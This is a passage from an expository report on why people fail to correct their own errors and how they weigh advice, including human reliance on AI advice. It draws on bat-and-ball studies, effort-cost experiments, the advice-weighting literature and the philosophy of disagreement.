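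People don't seem to have ignored the warnings, but slowing down did not reliably help them. A commenter in the online discussion *A Bat and Ball made me Sad* gives response times for a warning, shown with a big yellow icon, that many people go wrong because they don't take time to check. On Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, the average response time rose from 22 seconds to 33 with the warning, while the share of correct answers fell from 34% to 25%. In another sample, the time rose from 21 seconds to 37, and the share of correct answers rose from 43% to 52%. Some of the extra time must have gone into reading the warning, but probably not all of it.

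In eight further experiments, Meyer and Frederick told people that 10 cents is not the answer. Some participants saw this hint beside the answer box from the start. Others answered first, then saw the hint and could revise. Both groups improved by about 20 points. But Byrd notes in *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later* that nearly half of the online participants stuck with 10 cents.

Finally, the researchers used a version in which the bat and ball cost $110 together and the bat costs $100 more than the ball, so the ball costs $5. They asked some people to consider whether the answer could be $5, and told others that it was $5 and that they should enter 5.

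| What people saw with the problem | Participants | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 3,219 in all five warning studies | 13% in one control group |
| The simplest warning | (same studies) | 23% |
| "10 cents is not the answer" | 7,766 in eight experiments | 16 to 23 points more than without the hint |
| A request to consider $5 | 2,002 | 31% |
| The answer, with an instruction to enter it | 1,001 | 77% |

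The rows come from different studies, so small differences between them mean little. The share of people who solve the problem without help also varies a lot between samples. *Upon Repeated Reflection* found that 43.5% of workers on Mechanical Turk solved the standard problem unaided.

Even the modest effect of considering $5 may not come entirely from the number 5. Meyer, who joined the online discussion, reported that asking people to consider 10 raised correct answers from 13% to 19%. If about 13% of the people asked to consider 5 would have answered correctly without being asked, 6 points of their 18-point gain could have come from being asked to consider any answer at all.

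People in the discussion argued most about the 23% who failed to enter a number that was in front of them. Several blamed rushing, since respondents often want to get through this kind of survey quickly. But Meyer pointed out that 80% of the wrong entries were "10", which about 18% of all respondents gave. Getting 10 required finding two three-digit numbers and subtracting one from the other, which is more work than copying a 5. Another commenter suggested that these respondents suspected a trick, because it is strange for a question to supply its own answer. That seems more plausible to me than rushing, and Meyer acknowledged that paying for correct answers might even make people more suspicious.

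In the Marginal Revolution post *The Bat the Ball and the Hopeless*, an economist wrote that he or she would have liked to see a version of the study with payment, but doubted that the lack of it explains the results.

### The careless and the hopeless

Meyer and Frederick use the hint that 10 is wrong to sort people into three groups. People who answer correctly at the first attempt are "reflective", those who change their answer from 10 to 5 after the hint are "careless", and those who still don't reach 5 are "hopeless". Suppose 30 people in 100 solve the problem unaided and 20 more solve it after the hint. Of the 70 who made an error, 20 are careless and 50 are hopeless.

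The hint can't fully justify either label. "Careless" suggests that these people would have succeeded if they had taken more care, yet warnings to take care usually helped less than the hint did. Many of them may have lacked the information that 10 is wrong. Meyer and Frederick define the hopeless as people who are "unable or unwilling" to work out the answer, but the hint doesn't distinguish people who can't do the algebra from those who can't be bothered or don't believe the hint.

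In the comments on *Now here's a tour de force for ya*, a blog post about the studies, one reader objected that averages over thousands of people can't show how any individual reasons. One of Frederick's co-authors replied that psychologists need many observations to tell signal from noise. The objection applies less to the experiments in which the same person answered before and after the hint, because those show who changed their answer, though not why.

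Smaller experiments have followed individuals over many problems. In *You're wrong!*, Janssen, Raoelison and de Neys (2020) gave people 15 versions of the bat-and-ball problem and 15 control problems, in three blocks. Half of the participants learned in the middle block whether each answer was right. On average, this feedback had no significant effect on accuracy beyond the effect of repetition. The few people who did improve had slowed down more on the bat-and-ball versions before receiving any feedback, and they thought for longer after learning that they were wrong.

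*Repeated practice and feedback have minimal impact on the bat-and-ball problem*, a poster by the same researchers, seems to cover the same experiments, with 50 and 80 participants. After negative feedback, people took longer and showed stronger signs of detecting the conflict, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. Samples this small could easily miss a modest benefit, but the feedback affected noticing and thinking time more clearly than it affected the answers.

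### Checking one's own answer

Checking an answer of $10 takes two calculations. The prices would be $100 and $10, which correctly add up to $110 but differ by $90 instead of the required $100. Almost everyone can do this arithmetic, so people who answer $10 either skip the second calculation or do it and draw the wrong conclusion.

Meyer and Frederick tested this by asking people to compare the two prices. According to CUHK Business School's *The perks of having second thoughts*, they told one group that a bat cost $100 and a ball $10. Another group had to work out both prices by solving the bat-and-ball problem, and most of them also arrived at $100 and $10. The researchers then asked everyone whether the prices differed by $100. Hardly anyone in the group that had been given the prices thought so, but three quarters of the group that had worked them out maintained that they did.

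Poor arithmetic cannot explain the result, because both groups faced the same subtraction. Weaker reasoners in the second group cannot explain it either. Most people get the bat-and-ball problem wrong, so the first group must have included many who would have made the same error, and they had no trouble with the comparison.

Meyer concludes that a mistake often corrupts the later reasoning that would have exposed it. That may be right, but the wording of the problem may be a simpler explanation. The people who worked on the problem had read that the bat costs $100 more than the ball, and the others had not. When asked about the difference, those who had read this could have repeated it without subtracting anything. A third group could help separate these explanations by reading the problem along with a stranger's answer of $100 and $10, then saying whether those prices differ by $100. If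 this group did as badly as the people who had produced the prices themselves, the wording would explain the errors. If it did much better, producing the answer would matter in itself.

On either explanation, rereading one's own answer is a weaker check than it seems. A person who rereads "$100 and $10" with the problem in mind may see two prices that differ by $100, because the problem requires that difference. The check works better when the person compares the numbers as if for the first time.

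Meyer and Frederick also suggest that people check only approximately, and let an answer through if it is nearly right. Let T be the total price and D the difference the problem asks for. The tempting calculation gives T − D for the ball and leaves D for the bat. The real difference between these prices is:

D − (T − D) = 2D − T

Suppose a bat and a ball cost T dollars together, and the bat costs D dollars more than the ball. The tempting answer is T − D for the ball, which leaves D for the bat. The difference between these prices is too small by T − D. When T is $110 and D is $100, the shortfall is only $10, and a rough check might miss it. If D were $60, the tempting answer would be $50 for the ball and $60 for the bat, which differ by $10 instead of $60. The correct price of the ball is always (T − D)/2, so the algebra is equally hard in both versions.

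When Meyer and Frederick reduced the price difference, people slowed down and the share of correct answers rose from 14% to 57%. So about half of the people who would miss the standard version can solve a problem with the same structure when the tempting answer looks wrong. This improvement was larger than the one from the hint, but the results come from different experiments, so the comparison is only suggestive. Perhaps people who see for themselves that an answer is implausible never settle on it, while people who read a hint have to give up an answer they already believe.

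### When a correction is worth the effort

Sirota, Juanchich and Holford (2023), in *Rationally Irrational*, offer a different explanation, in which people may know that they are wrong and reasonably decide not to do anything about it. They borrow a formula from research on how people allocate mental effort:

EVC(c, s) = Σ P(xᵢ | c, s) · v(xᵢ) − cost(c)

EVC is the expected value of control, c is the effort a person might put in, s is their current situation, and the xᵢ are the possible outcomes. P is the chance of each outcome given that effort, and v is its value to the person. If the only outcome that matters is getting the answer right, the rule is to correct an error when the chance of success times the benefit outweighs the effort.

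Suppose being right is worth 10 points to someone and the effort of rethinking subtracts 4. With a 60% chance of success, rethinking is worth 6 − 4 = 2, so they should do it. With a 30% chance, it is worth 3 − 4 = −1, so they should keep their answer. The break-even point is 40%. Sirota and colleagues give the example of an eight-year-old who will correct her multiplication in return for ice cream, but not calculus problems, because she has no chance of getting them right.

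Five experiments with 5,908 participants tested the idea. In the first, people answered ten puzzles and then unexpectedly saw them again. In one puzzle, Mary's father has five daughters, four of whom are called Nana, Nene, Nini and Nono, and people have to name the fifth. Many say Nunu, but the answer is Mary. On the second attempt, some participants saw a hint that the most common wrong answer was wrong, and some earned 10 pence for each correct answer.

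With neither the hint nor the money, people corrected an average of 13% of their errors. The money raised this to 16%, the hint to 23%, and both together to 27%. Even with both, people kept nearly three quarters of their errors. About a third of the wrong answers were not the common one, so some of these people had no reason to think the hint applied to them. With the hint, confidence in the wrong answers fell by only about 1 point on a 100-point scale, while it rose by 7 points among people with neither the hint nor the money.

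We can't tell from these figures whether people were unwilling or unable to correct their errors, because they still had to find the right answer. The second and third experiments removed that difficulty. Each puzzle had only two options, the correct answer and the tempting wrong one, and a person's first answer stood unless they changed it. Participants in the feedback conditions learned that their answer was wrong, what the right answer was, and why, so they only had to select the other option to correct it.

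The researchers then gave some people an extra task whenever they changed an answer. They had to sort ten words into three categories by their number of letters and vowels, and couldn't move on until every word was in the right place. In a pre-test, this took a median of 1.3 minutes. In the third experiment, the researchers also offered some participants 20 pence for each correction. The table shows the average share of errors that people corrected.

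| | No extra task | Sorting task | Sorting task and 20p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2, no feedback | 21% | 18% | – |
| Experiment 2, answer explained | 95% | 85% | – |
| Experiment 3, answer explained | 95% | 84% | 94% |

With the answer explained, the chance of success is close to 1, so the formula reduces to whether being right is worth more than the effort. Most people found it worth a minute of sorting words, but for about one error in ten it wasn't, and 20 pence made up nearly all of the difference. For example, if being right is worth 3 to someone and the effort of sorting counts as 4, they keep the error, but an extra payment worth 2 would lead them to correct it.

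People's own explanations are consistent with this. In the second experiment, people who had left at least one error uncorrected rated possible reasons for doing so from 1 to 7. Without feedback, the main reason was that they thought their answer was right (6.2 without the sorting task and 6.1 with it). Among people who had read the explanation and faced the sorting task, that reason averaged 3.3, while "too much time" averaged 4.2. But the 57 people who kept an error after reading the explanation, with no sorting task, mostly still thought they had been right (5.1).

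Sorting words is a chore added to the correction and has nothing to do with reasoning, as Sirota and colleagues acknowledge. Their last two experiments tied the effort and the reward to the reasoning itself. In the fourth, people first answered six puzzles in about 10 seconds each. For each puzzle they got wrong, they then had 40 seconds to retry it and count the letter A in a grid of 100 letters, too little time to do both properly. People corrected 35% of their errors when neither task earned a bonus, 31% when the counting paid 40 pence, and 39% when the puzzle did.

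In the fifth study, people who failed to solve a puzzle within 15 seconds could choose whether to retry it and for how long. An offer of 30 pence raised the average time they chose from 26 seconds to 32, and the share who corrected the error from 49.5% to 72.6%. The effect is large, but it comes from one verbal puzzle with four options. People knew their first choice was wrong, so those who had picked an option had a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly.

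The experiments show that feedback, costs and rewards affect correction in the directions the formula predicts, but they are a weaker test of the formula itself. The formula uses the chance of success, benefit and cost as the person sees them, so researchers can always explain an uncorrected error afterwards by supposing that the person saw little benefit or a large cost. To test whether people multiply chance by benefit, researchers would have to measure or vary each separately. Sirota and colleagues note that the explanations they gave participants don't do this, because the explanations revealed the answer as well as improving the chance of success.

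### Unable, unwilling or misled by the first answer

Some people clearly keep a wrong answer because they are unwilling to change it. In the second and third experiments, the screen showed the right answer with an explanation, yet adding a one-minute sorting task roughly tripled the share of errors that people kept, from 5% to about 15%. Neither inability nor reasoning corrupted by the first answer can explain this increase, because the same explanation persuaded nearly everyone when there was no sorting task.

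It is less convincing as the main reason people fail the puzzles. Participants who saw warnings spent longer on the bat-and-ball problem without reliably doing better. Money also helps only a little. Meyer cites a study by Ben Enke and colleagues, who offered students in Nairobi a full month's salary and found a gain of 13 points. In another result from Meyer and Frederick's paper, quoted in the online discussion, 16 of 22 Yale undergraduates who had made the common error chose to receive $2 if they were right rather than $1 for certain. Someone who wants to make the most money should choose that only if they think they are more likely right than wrong. These students thought they had the answer, so they weren't declining to fix an error they knew about.

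Inability explains more of the failures that remain after a hint. In the fourth experiment of Sirota and colleagues, switching the payment from one task to the other changed accuracy at counting letters by 23 points (from 30% to 53%), but changed the correction of puzzles by only 8 points. Everyone can count letters, so extra effort helps, but someone who doesn't see how a puzzle works can try harder and still fail. Sirota and colleagues also mention an experiment in which people had to give a different answer on their second guess at the bat-and-ball problem. They tended to choose an option closer to the right one, but were not right more often. They seem to have known roughly where the error was but not how to fix it.

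But the people who solve the problem when the price difference is smaller must be able to do the algebra, or at least to find the answer some other way. They fail on the standard version because $10 looks right. The price comparison supports this explanation, as do the respondents who typed "10" when told to enter 5. This evidence is less clean than the evidence from the sorting experiments. The price comparison depends on the third group described above, and the respondents who typed "10" may have been trying to avoid what they thought was a trick.

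These explanations can also apply to the same person in turn. Sirota and colleagues speculate that someone might try to correct an answer, fail, and lower their estimate of the chance of success until it no longer seems worth trying. They might then start to justify the answer instead. An experimenter who saw only the final answer couldn't tell that the person had gone through these stages.

Most uncorrected errors in these puzzles seem to come from people who still think they are right or who don't know what else to answer. A full explanation helps both groups. Telling people only that they are wrong, or asking them to be careful, still leaves them to work out the right answer, which is the hardest part.

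### Judgments with no provable answer

A short explanation can show that the answer to each puzzle in these experiments is right, such as "Mary" for the puzzle about the five daughters. Many judgments that people make with advice can't be settled this way, such as which of two candidates to hire, so the 95% correction rate is probably far higher than anyone could expect for them.

The formula doesn't predict whether people would reconsider such judgments more or less often. They may never find out whether a change was an improvement, which makes rethinking less attractive. But a bad hire costs far more than 20 pence, so the possible benefit of rethinking is larger. People may also be right to keep their first judgment, whereas the feedback in these experiments was always correct.

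Meyer expects the same errors in financial decisions. Someone who borrows $100 and repays $10 a month for a year pays back $120, which looks like an interest rate of 20%. The effective annual rate is actually 41.3%, because the borrower repays most of the money well before the end of the year. Meyer predicts that people will keep the 20% answer even after hearing why it is wrong. This is only a prediction, and the loan question still has a provable answer.

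The closest evidence on other kinds of belief concerns superstition. Sirota and colleagues cite work by Jane Risen and by Daniel Walco and Risen, which challenges the assumption that people automatically correct a belief once they notice it is mistaken. This supports the idea that noticing an error and correcting it are separate outside mathematical puzzles too, but it provides little evidence of how often people would revise a judgment that informed people can reasonably disagree about.

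## How people treat someone else's answer, and how much weight it deserves

In the price-comparison experiment, people who had worked out the prices themselves missed an error that others caught easily. That result doesn't show whether people are less critical of an answer because it is their own. One way to test this is to show people their own reasoning and lead them to believe it came from someone else.

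### People's own arguments in disguise

In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) used a trick to do this. They recruited 237 people online and gave them five syllogisms, short problems about what follows logically from a set of statements. Participants chose one of five answers to each problem and explained their choice. They then saw all five problems again, each with a reminder of their own answer alongside an answer and explanation that supposedly came from another participant. They could change their answer.

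On one problem, the reminder was false. The researchers told people who had answered wrongly that they had given the right answer, and people who had answered correctly that they had given the most common wrong one. The answer and explanation attributed to another participant were the person's own from a few minutes earlier.

Afterwards, the researchers described the trick, asked people whether they had noticed it, and excluded everyone who said yes. More than half of the others had rejected their own argument and kept the answer they had never given.

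| | Said they noticed | Rejected their own argument | When it supported an invalid answer | When it supported a valid answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (237 people) | 53% | 56% | 66% | 41% |
| Experiment 2 (174 people) | 46% | 58% | 69% | 43% |

The second experiment added a step at the start, in which people gave a quick answer. They then had to justify it and could change it. Having to justify their answers did little to help people spot bad ones. On the problem that the researchers later manipulated, people changed 17% of their invalid answers and 13% of their valid ones. (The paper's discussion section gives 5% for the invalid answers, not the 17% in its results section.) So most of these people had been satisfied with arguments that they would soon reject.

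People may have rejected some of the "other person's" arguments out of loyalty to the answer they believed was theirs, not because they found a flaw. Loyalty alone can't explain why they rejected more arguments for invalid answers than for valid ones, but it helps explain why their accuracy improved. In the first experiment, the share of correct answers on the manipulated problem rose from 41% to 62%. If people had rejected 56% of the arguments whatever their quality, the share would still have risen to about 51%, because most people had been wrong at first and the trick presented the right answer to all of them as their own. So perhaps half of the improvement came from the experiment's design.

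Both experiments excluded people who said they had noticed the trick. This removed 64% of those who had answered correctly and 41% of those who had answered wrongly in the first experiment, and 61% and 30% in the second. People who understood a problem well could probably recognize their own explanation of it, so those who remained may have included many lucky guessers with poor explanations. If so, the experiments understate how well people can tell good arguments from bad. But the results come from the less observant half of the sample, and the other half might have behaved differently.

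### Reasoning as a tool for exchange

Hugo Mercier, one of the researchers behind these experiments, had already proposed a theory that predicts the result. In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), Mercier and Sperber argue that reasoning evolved mainly so that people could exchange arguments. Listeners can't take everything on trust, because speakers may be mistaken or dishonest. But listeners with no special reason to trust a speaker can still be persuaded by arguments they can check for themselves.

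The theory predicts that people will be one-sided and lazy when they produce arguments, and demanding but fair when they evaluate other people's. Mercier, in *The Argumentative Theory* (2016), imagines a couple, Martin and Sarah, choosing between two apartments. Martin prefers the one in Brooklyn because it would shorten his commute. He could try to anticipate all of Sarah's objections, but it's easier to wait and hear them. If she says that her own commute would get longer, he can reply that she only makes it twice a week. He can start with a weak argument because he can strengthen his case as they talk.

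Someone reasoning alone has nobody to raise objections. Similarly, when the person making an argument can't follow it up, nobody answers the listener's objections. Mercier suggests that if Sarah and Martin were texting and Martin's phone stopped working, Sarah might think of counterarguments, get no reply, and become more confident that she was right. He expects a weak argument against a strong opinion to have no effect or to backfire.

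The main objection is that reasoning seems to exist to improve a person's own thinking, by correcting bad intuitions and helping with unfamiliar problems. Most dual-process theorists hold some version of this view, and reasoning on one's own clearly does help sometimes. In the experiment by Isler and Yilmaz, people with no time limit got more questions right than people who had to hurry. Mercier and Sperber accept that reasoning has such benefits, but compare them to running. People can run on their feet, but the shape of human feet suits walking better, which suggests that walking is their main function. Similarly, they argue, if reasoning were mainly for correcting one's own mistakes, people wouldn't use it so often to defend them.

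This reply is reasonable but not decisive. People may defend their first answer because they already think it's right and looking for faults in it takes effort. That would produce the same one-sidedness without any special adaptation for argument. Experiments on living people are unlikely to settle what reasoning evolved for, but people treat their own arguments differently from other people's either way.

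### Reasons and bare answers

If people judge others' arguments fairly well, a good argument should change their minds even when it comes from a stranger. In *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (2014), Trouche, Sander and Mercier gave 42 students in Paris the three questions of the Cognitive Reflection Test. After answering each question, students read an earlier participant's answer and short justification, with no sign of how confident or expert that person was. Students who were wrong and read an argument for the right answer switched to it 45% of the time, and no student who was right switched to a wrong answer.

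The arguments for the right answer were easy to check. One was that a ball at 5 cents and a bat at $1.05 differ in price by a dollar and add up to $1.10. The argument for 10 cents was based on a price of $1 for the bat, which is the original mistake.

No group in this experiment saw an answer without an argument, so we can't attribute the 45% to the arguments alone. *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs* (Claidière, Trouche and Mercier) compared discussion with seeing answers alone, in large groups working on a reasoning problem. The correct but counterintuitive answer spread when people could discuss it, but spread little or not at all when they could only show each other their answers.

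People can also adopt a confident partner's wrong answer. The 2014 paper describes an experiment by Zarnoth and Sniezek in which pairs of people solved easy mathematical problems. All 24 pairs adopted the more confident partner's answer when it was right, but 7 of 12 pairs still did when it was wrong. Reasons may also matter less when nobody can check them against a provable answer. For example, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports that an AI's advice swayed people whether or not it came with reasons.

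### How far people move towards advice

Most research on advice uses bare answers, usually numbers. In the standard experiment, a person makes an estimate, sees an advisor's estimate, and then gives a final one. Researchers summarize the result as the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

Suppose someone estimates that life expectancy in a country is 60 years, sees an advisor's estimate of 80, and settles on 66. They moved 6 of the 20 years toward the advisor's estimate, so the weight of advice is 0.3. A weight of 0 means they ignored the advice, 0.5 means they averaged the two estimates, and 1 means they adopted the advice. The measure is undefined when the advice matches the first estimate, and it can only be 0 or 1 when people choose between two options.

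People typically move between 20% and 30% of the way, according to Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*. Researchers call this discounting, because a person usually has no reason to think that the advisor is worse than they are. *Context of advice*, a chapter of an Oxford thesis, explains that an ideal judge would give an advisor who is at least as good at least as much weight as their own estimate. If the two people's errors are independent and neither consistently guesses too high or too low, the best weight is:

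best weight = V₁ / (V₁ + V₂)

V₁ is the person's average squared error and V₂ the advisor's. If the two are equal, the best weight is 0.5.

People lose little accuracy by partly discounting advice from someone as accurate as they are. If a person's own estimate has an average squared error of V₁, the advisor's has V₂, and the two errors are uncorrelated, then giving the advice a weight of w produces an average squared error of (1 − w)²V₁ + w²V₂. When V₁ and V₂ are both 1, ignoring the advice leaves an error of 1, moving 30% of the way towards it reduces the error to 0.58, and moving halfway reduces it to the minimum of 0.50. Moving 30% of the way therefore achieves more than four fifths of the possible reduction. Discounting loses more accuracy when the advisor is much better. If V₁ is still 1 but V₂ is 0.25, the best weight is 0.8, which reduces the error to 0.20, while moving 30% of the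 way leaves an error of 0.51.

An average weight of 0.3 could mean that everyone moves 30% of the way towards the advice, or that 70% of people ignore it and 30% adopt it completely. Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, separated these possibilities in a meta-analysis of 49 studies with more than 100,000 observations. Their model estimates how likely a person is to ignore the advice, adopt it or compromise, and then how far those who compromise move. Compromise was the most common response overall, and full adoption was fairly rare. But people and studies varied widely, and in some studies people ignored advice more often than they compromised.

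### Why people hold back

People may discount advice for several reasons, and more than one may apply. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* mentions two: people may anchor on their first estimate and adjust it too little, or they may favor it because they know their own reasons and not the advisor's. They may also think that they are better than the advisor. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* reports that people discounted advice less when they were less confident in their own estimate and when they trusted the advisor more.

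Trouche and colleagues (2018) tested whether people favor their own estimates because they remember the reasons for them. People estimated life expectancy in eight countries. Later, on one question, the researchers presented an arbitrary number as the person's own estimate and the person's real estimate as advice. If the explanation is right, people should have preferred the "advice".

The 76 people who didn't notice the trick gave the advice an average weight of 0.39, so they stayed closer to a number they had never chosen. This weight was higher than the 0.23 on ordinary questions, perhaps because their real estimate was familiar or because they remembered some of their reasons for it. In a second experiment, the researchers made both numbers familiar by swapping each person's own estimates for two different countries. The weight on the swapped questions was only 0.26.

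People might still have invented reasons for the number they thought was theirs. To test this, the researchers told another group to answer as quickly as possible. The weight of advice on the swapped questions was 0.22, so hurrying didn't make people more receptive. But the instruction only cut the average time per question from 6.3 seconds to 5.4, which is still long enough to think of a reason. People who took longer weren't more resistant to the advice, which is better evidence against this explanation.

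Trouche and colleagues conclude that people discount advice by default, as a precaution against advisors whose interests differ from their own. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, another chapter of the Oxford thesis, argues similarly that people in these experiments would do better if they took more advice, but that too much trust can hurt them elsewhere. That risk may well explain why people discount advice, but it justifies doing so less when the advisor has a known record and no reason to mislead them.

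### Near and distant advice

People might give advice less weight the further it is from their own estimate. In experiments Ilan Yaniv published in 2004, people gave near advice the most weight and distant advice the least. But he sorted the advice into only three groups by distance, which could hide what happens when advice is very close.

Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, ran six experiments in which the advice differed from a person's estimate by anything from 5% to 150%. Their combined results fit a curve that is roughly:

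weight of advice = 0.013 + 0.101 ln(d) − 0.0016d

Here d is the distance of the advice from the first estimate, as a percentage of that estimate. For someone whose first estimate is 100, the curve gives these results:

| Advice | Weight of advice | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 105 | 0.17 | 101 |
| 120 | 0.28 | 106 |
| 164 | 0.33 | 121 |
| 250 | 0.28 | 142 |

People give the least weight to advice very near their own estimate, mainly because they often see no point in changing it by so little. The weight of advice peaks at a distance of about 64% and then declines slightly, though the decline wasn't statistically reliable in the combined data. People's estimates moved further in absolute terms as the advice became more distant, so a low weight of advice can go with a large change in the estimate.

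Advice close to people's own estimates also made them more confident, which the weight doesn't measure. *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* similarly found that when a good advisor largely agrees with someone, that person's estimate and its accuracy hardly change. According to the paper's subtitle, advice can exacerbate overconfidence. Whether the extra confidence is justified depends on how independent the two estimates are. Schultze and colleagues couldn't judge this, because they generated the advice from each person's own estimate.

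### Sincere dissent and the devil's advocate

Disagreement might be useful even when nobody adopts the other answer, if it makes people consider more possibilities. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has long argued that dissent does this even when the dissenter is wrong. She describes two experiments in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018).

In the first, groups of four people sat behind partitions and discussed by computer how much compensation to award in a personal injury case. Every participant favored a low award. The messages they saw were scripted, and two of the supposed group members always agreed with them. The third either agreed or argued for a high award. This dissenter made the same arguments to everyone, but some participants believed that the dissenter was sincere, and others knew that the experimenter had asked the dissenter to play devil's advocate.

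Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter produced the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts supporting the position they already held. In this report's terms, the sincere dissenter seems to have prompted open deliberation, and the devil's advocate seems to have prompted rationalization.

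In the second experiment, groups discussed a management problem and then proposed as many solutions as they could. This time there were three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real view the group didn't know, one the group knew disagreed with the assigned position, and one the group knew agreed with it. The third differed from a sincere dissenter only in having been asked to argue. Even so, only sincere dissent led people to propose more solutions and more creative ones.

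Nemeth suggests that people engage less with someone playing a role because they can't hope to change that person's mind, and because playing one takes no courage. This may be right, but the experiments don't isolate either cause. Her article also gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so it's hard to say how large the difference was. Neither experiment measured accuracy, so we don't know whether people who thought of more arguments on both sides, or of more solutions, ended up with better answers.

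The results suggest that people don't judge arguments purely on their merits. The words were the same in every condition, but people responded differently because of what they believed about the speaker. Those beliefs may matter less when the argument is a short proof about the price of a ball than when it concerns a fair award for pain and suffering.

### How often the other answer is right

How people respond to disagreement is a separate question from how they should respond. Suppose a person and an advisor answer 100 questions with two options each. The person is right 70% of the time and the advisor 80%, and their errors are independent. The results would then look like this on average:

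| | Advisor right | Advisor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 56 | 14 |
| Person wrong | 24 | 6 |

A person and an advisor disagree in 38 of 100 cases, and the advisor is right in 24 of those, or 63%. They agree in the other 62, and are both right in 56 of those, or 90%. Someone who knows only these figures should switch to the advisor's answer whenever the two answers differ, but shouldn't feel very sure of it.

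People who learned from similar sources tend to make the same mistakes. If the person and the advisor share so many errors that they disagree in only 20 cases, the advisor must be right in 15 of those (75%) and the person in 5, because the advisor still has 10 more correct answers overall. But they are both right in only 65 of the 80 cases where they agree, so their shared answer is correct 81% of the time instead of 90%.

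More generally, let p be the person's accuracy, q the advisor's, and D the share of cases in which they disagree. Then:

advisor right, given disagreement = 1/2 + (q − p) / 2D

both right, given agreement = (p + q − D) / 2(1 − D)

With accuracies of 70% and 80%, D can be anything from 10% to 50%:

| Disagreements per 100 cases | Advisor right when they disagree | Both right when they agree | Score if the person always picked the right side |
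|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 78% | 80% |
| 20 | 75% | 81% | 85% |
| 38 | 63% | 90% | 94% |
| 50 | 60% | 100% | 100% |

Someone who always adopts the advisor's answer scores 80% in every row. The last column gives the highest score a person could reach by thinking carefully about the disagreements. With independent errors, a person who could always tell which answer was right would gain 14 points over always deferring, but with 20 disagreements they would gain only 5. Shared errors make disagreement rarer, so there is less to gain from thinking about it. They also make agreement weaker evidence that the answer is right.

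Thinking again can also leave people with a lower score than copying the advisor would. A person who reconsiders all 38 disagreements and gets half of them right scores 75%, which is still better than ignoring the advisor. To beat copying, they have to get more than 63% of the disagreements right, or more than 75% if there are only 20.

### Equal weight or better reasons

Philosophers have debated a simpler version of this problem, in which the two people are *epistemic peers*, equally well informed and equally good at judging the question. In *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), David Christensen imagines friends splitting a restaurant bill. One calculates in their head that each person owes $43, and another, who is just as reliable at arithmetic, gets $45. Christensen thinks both should become much less confident, since neither can reasonably dismiss the other's answer just because it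 differs from their own.

Adam Elga defends the same position, known as the equal weight view, in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007). On this view, a person should weight their own answer by how likely they would have thought it, before working through the question, that they would be right if the two disagreed. For peers, that probability is 50%. In the example above, it is 37% for the person and 63% for the advisor. "Equal weight" here means that the person's answer gets no extra weight for being their own. Elga argues that extra weight would have absurd results, because someone who kept siding with themselves could conclude after many disagreements that they were the better judge, without ever checking who had been right.

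The view doesn't require people to take every answer seriously. If the friend had said that each share was $450, more than the whole bill, it would be reasonable to assume that the friend had made a mistake, because anyone could have said beforehand that an absurd answer is probably wrong.

Thomas Kelly objects that this leaves out the reasons behind each opinion. In *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005), he argues that if one of two peers has judged the evidence correctly and the other hasn't, the evidence still favors the first after they discover that they disagree, because their opinions roughly cancel out and the original evidence remains. In later work he gave the other person's opinion more weight, but still held that what someone should believe depends partly on how good their reasons are. On his view, it would be a mistake to treat the 14 people who were right in the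 example the same as the 24 who were wrong.

Christensen and Elga can reply that each of the 38 people believes they have the better reasons. Advice to follow the better reasons helps only someone who can tell which reasons are better. The experiments suggest that people are bad at this when they review their own arguments and better when they read someone else's.

The results from the Paris students give a rough idea of how much reading the other side's reasons might help. Suppose the person reads the advisor's argument in each disagreement and, like those students, always keeps a right answer and switches from a wrong one 45% of the time. With 38 disagreements, about 25 would then end correctly, one more than if the person had always deferred. With 20 disagreements, about 12 would, compared with 15 from always deferring. The 45% rate comes from a small experiment on problems whose answers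 are easy to prove, so these figures are probably optimistic for most other questions.

Kelly seems right that good reasons can justify keeping an answer when a better advisor disagrees, but only if the person can recognize good reasons reliably enough to be right more often than the advisor. When a person sees only the advisor's answer, or can't judge the reasons behind it, the equal weight view gives better guidance. Someone who knows a relevant fact that the advisor lacks is in a different position, because the advisor's record doesn't measure how well the advisor does without that fact.

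## What people do when an AI's answer differs from theirs

When a person disagrees with a more accurate advisor, the advisor is more likely to be right, so anyone who can't tell which answer is better should switch to the advisor's. People mostly don't switch when the advisor is an AI. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared decisions made with and without AI advice in ten existing datasets, with over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. Each decision was a question with two possible answers, such as whether a skin lesion was cancerous or whether a video was a deepfake.

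People disagreed with the AI in about a third of cases. When they did, they adopted the AI's answer only 34% of the time if it was right, and kept their own 80% of the time if the AI was wrong.

Rejecting an AI's right answer is called *under-reliance*, and accepting a wrong one is called *over-reliance*. In an average 100 cases, the AI disagreed with people and was right in 21, and wrong in 13. At the rates above, people would make about 14 under-reliance errors and fewer than 3 over-reliance errors.

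These rates are rough. In six of the datasets, the same people judged the same cases with and without the AI, which showed who switched. But in the two colonoscopy datasets, the judgments were at least two weeks apart, and a doctor might change some diagnoses in that time whatever the AI suggested. In the other four datasets, different people judged with and without the AI, and the researchers inferred switching from the difference between the groups. If everyone without the AI already agreed with its answer, they recorded zero acceptance for that case, which lowers the average. They also recorded zero, not a negative number, when people who saw the AI's answer moved away from it, which raises the average.

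### Reluctance and discrimination

Someone who never listened to the AI would keep their own answer every time the AI was wrong, so the 80% alone is not evidence of good judgment. Berger and colleagues therefore distinguish between *discrimination*, the ability to tell right AI answers from wrong ones, and a general reluctance to accept AI answers.

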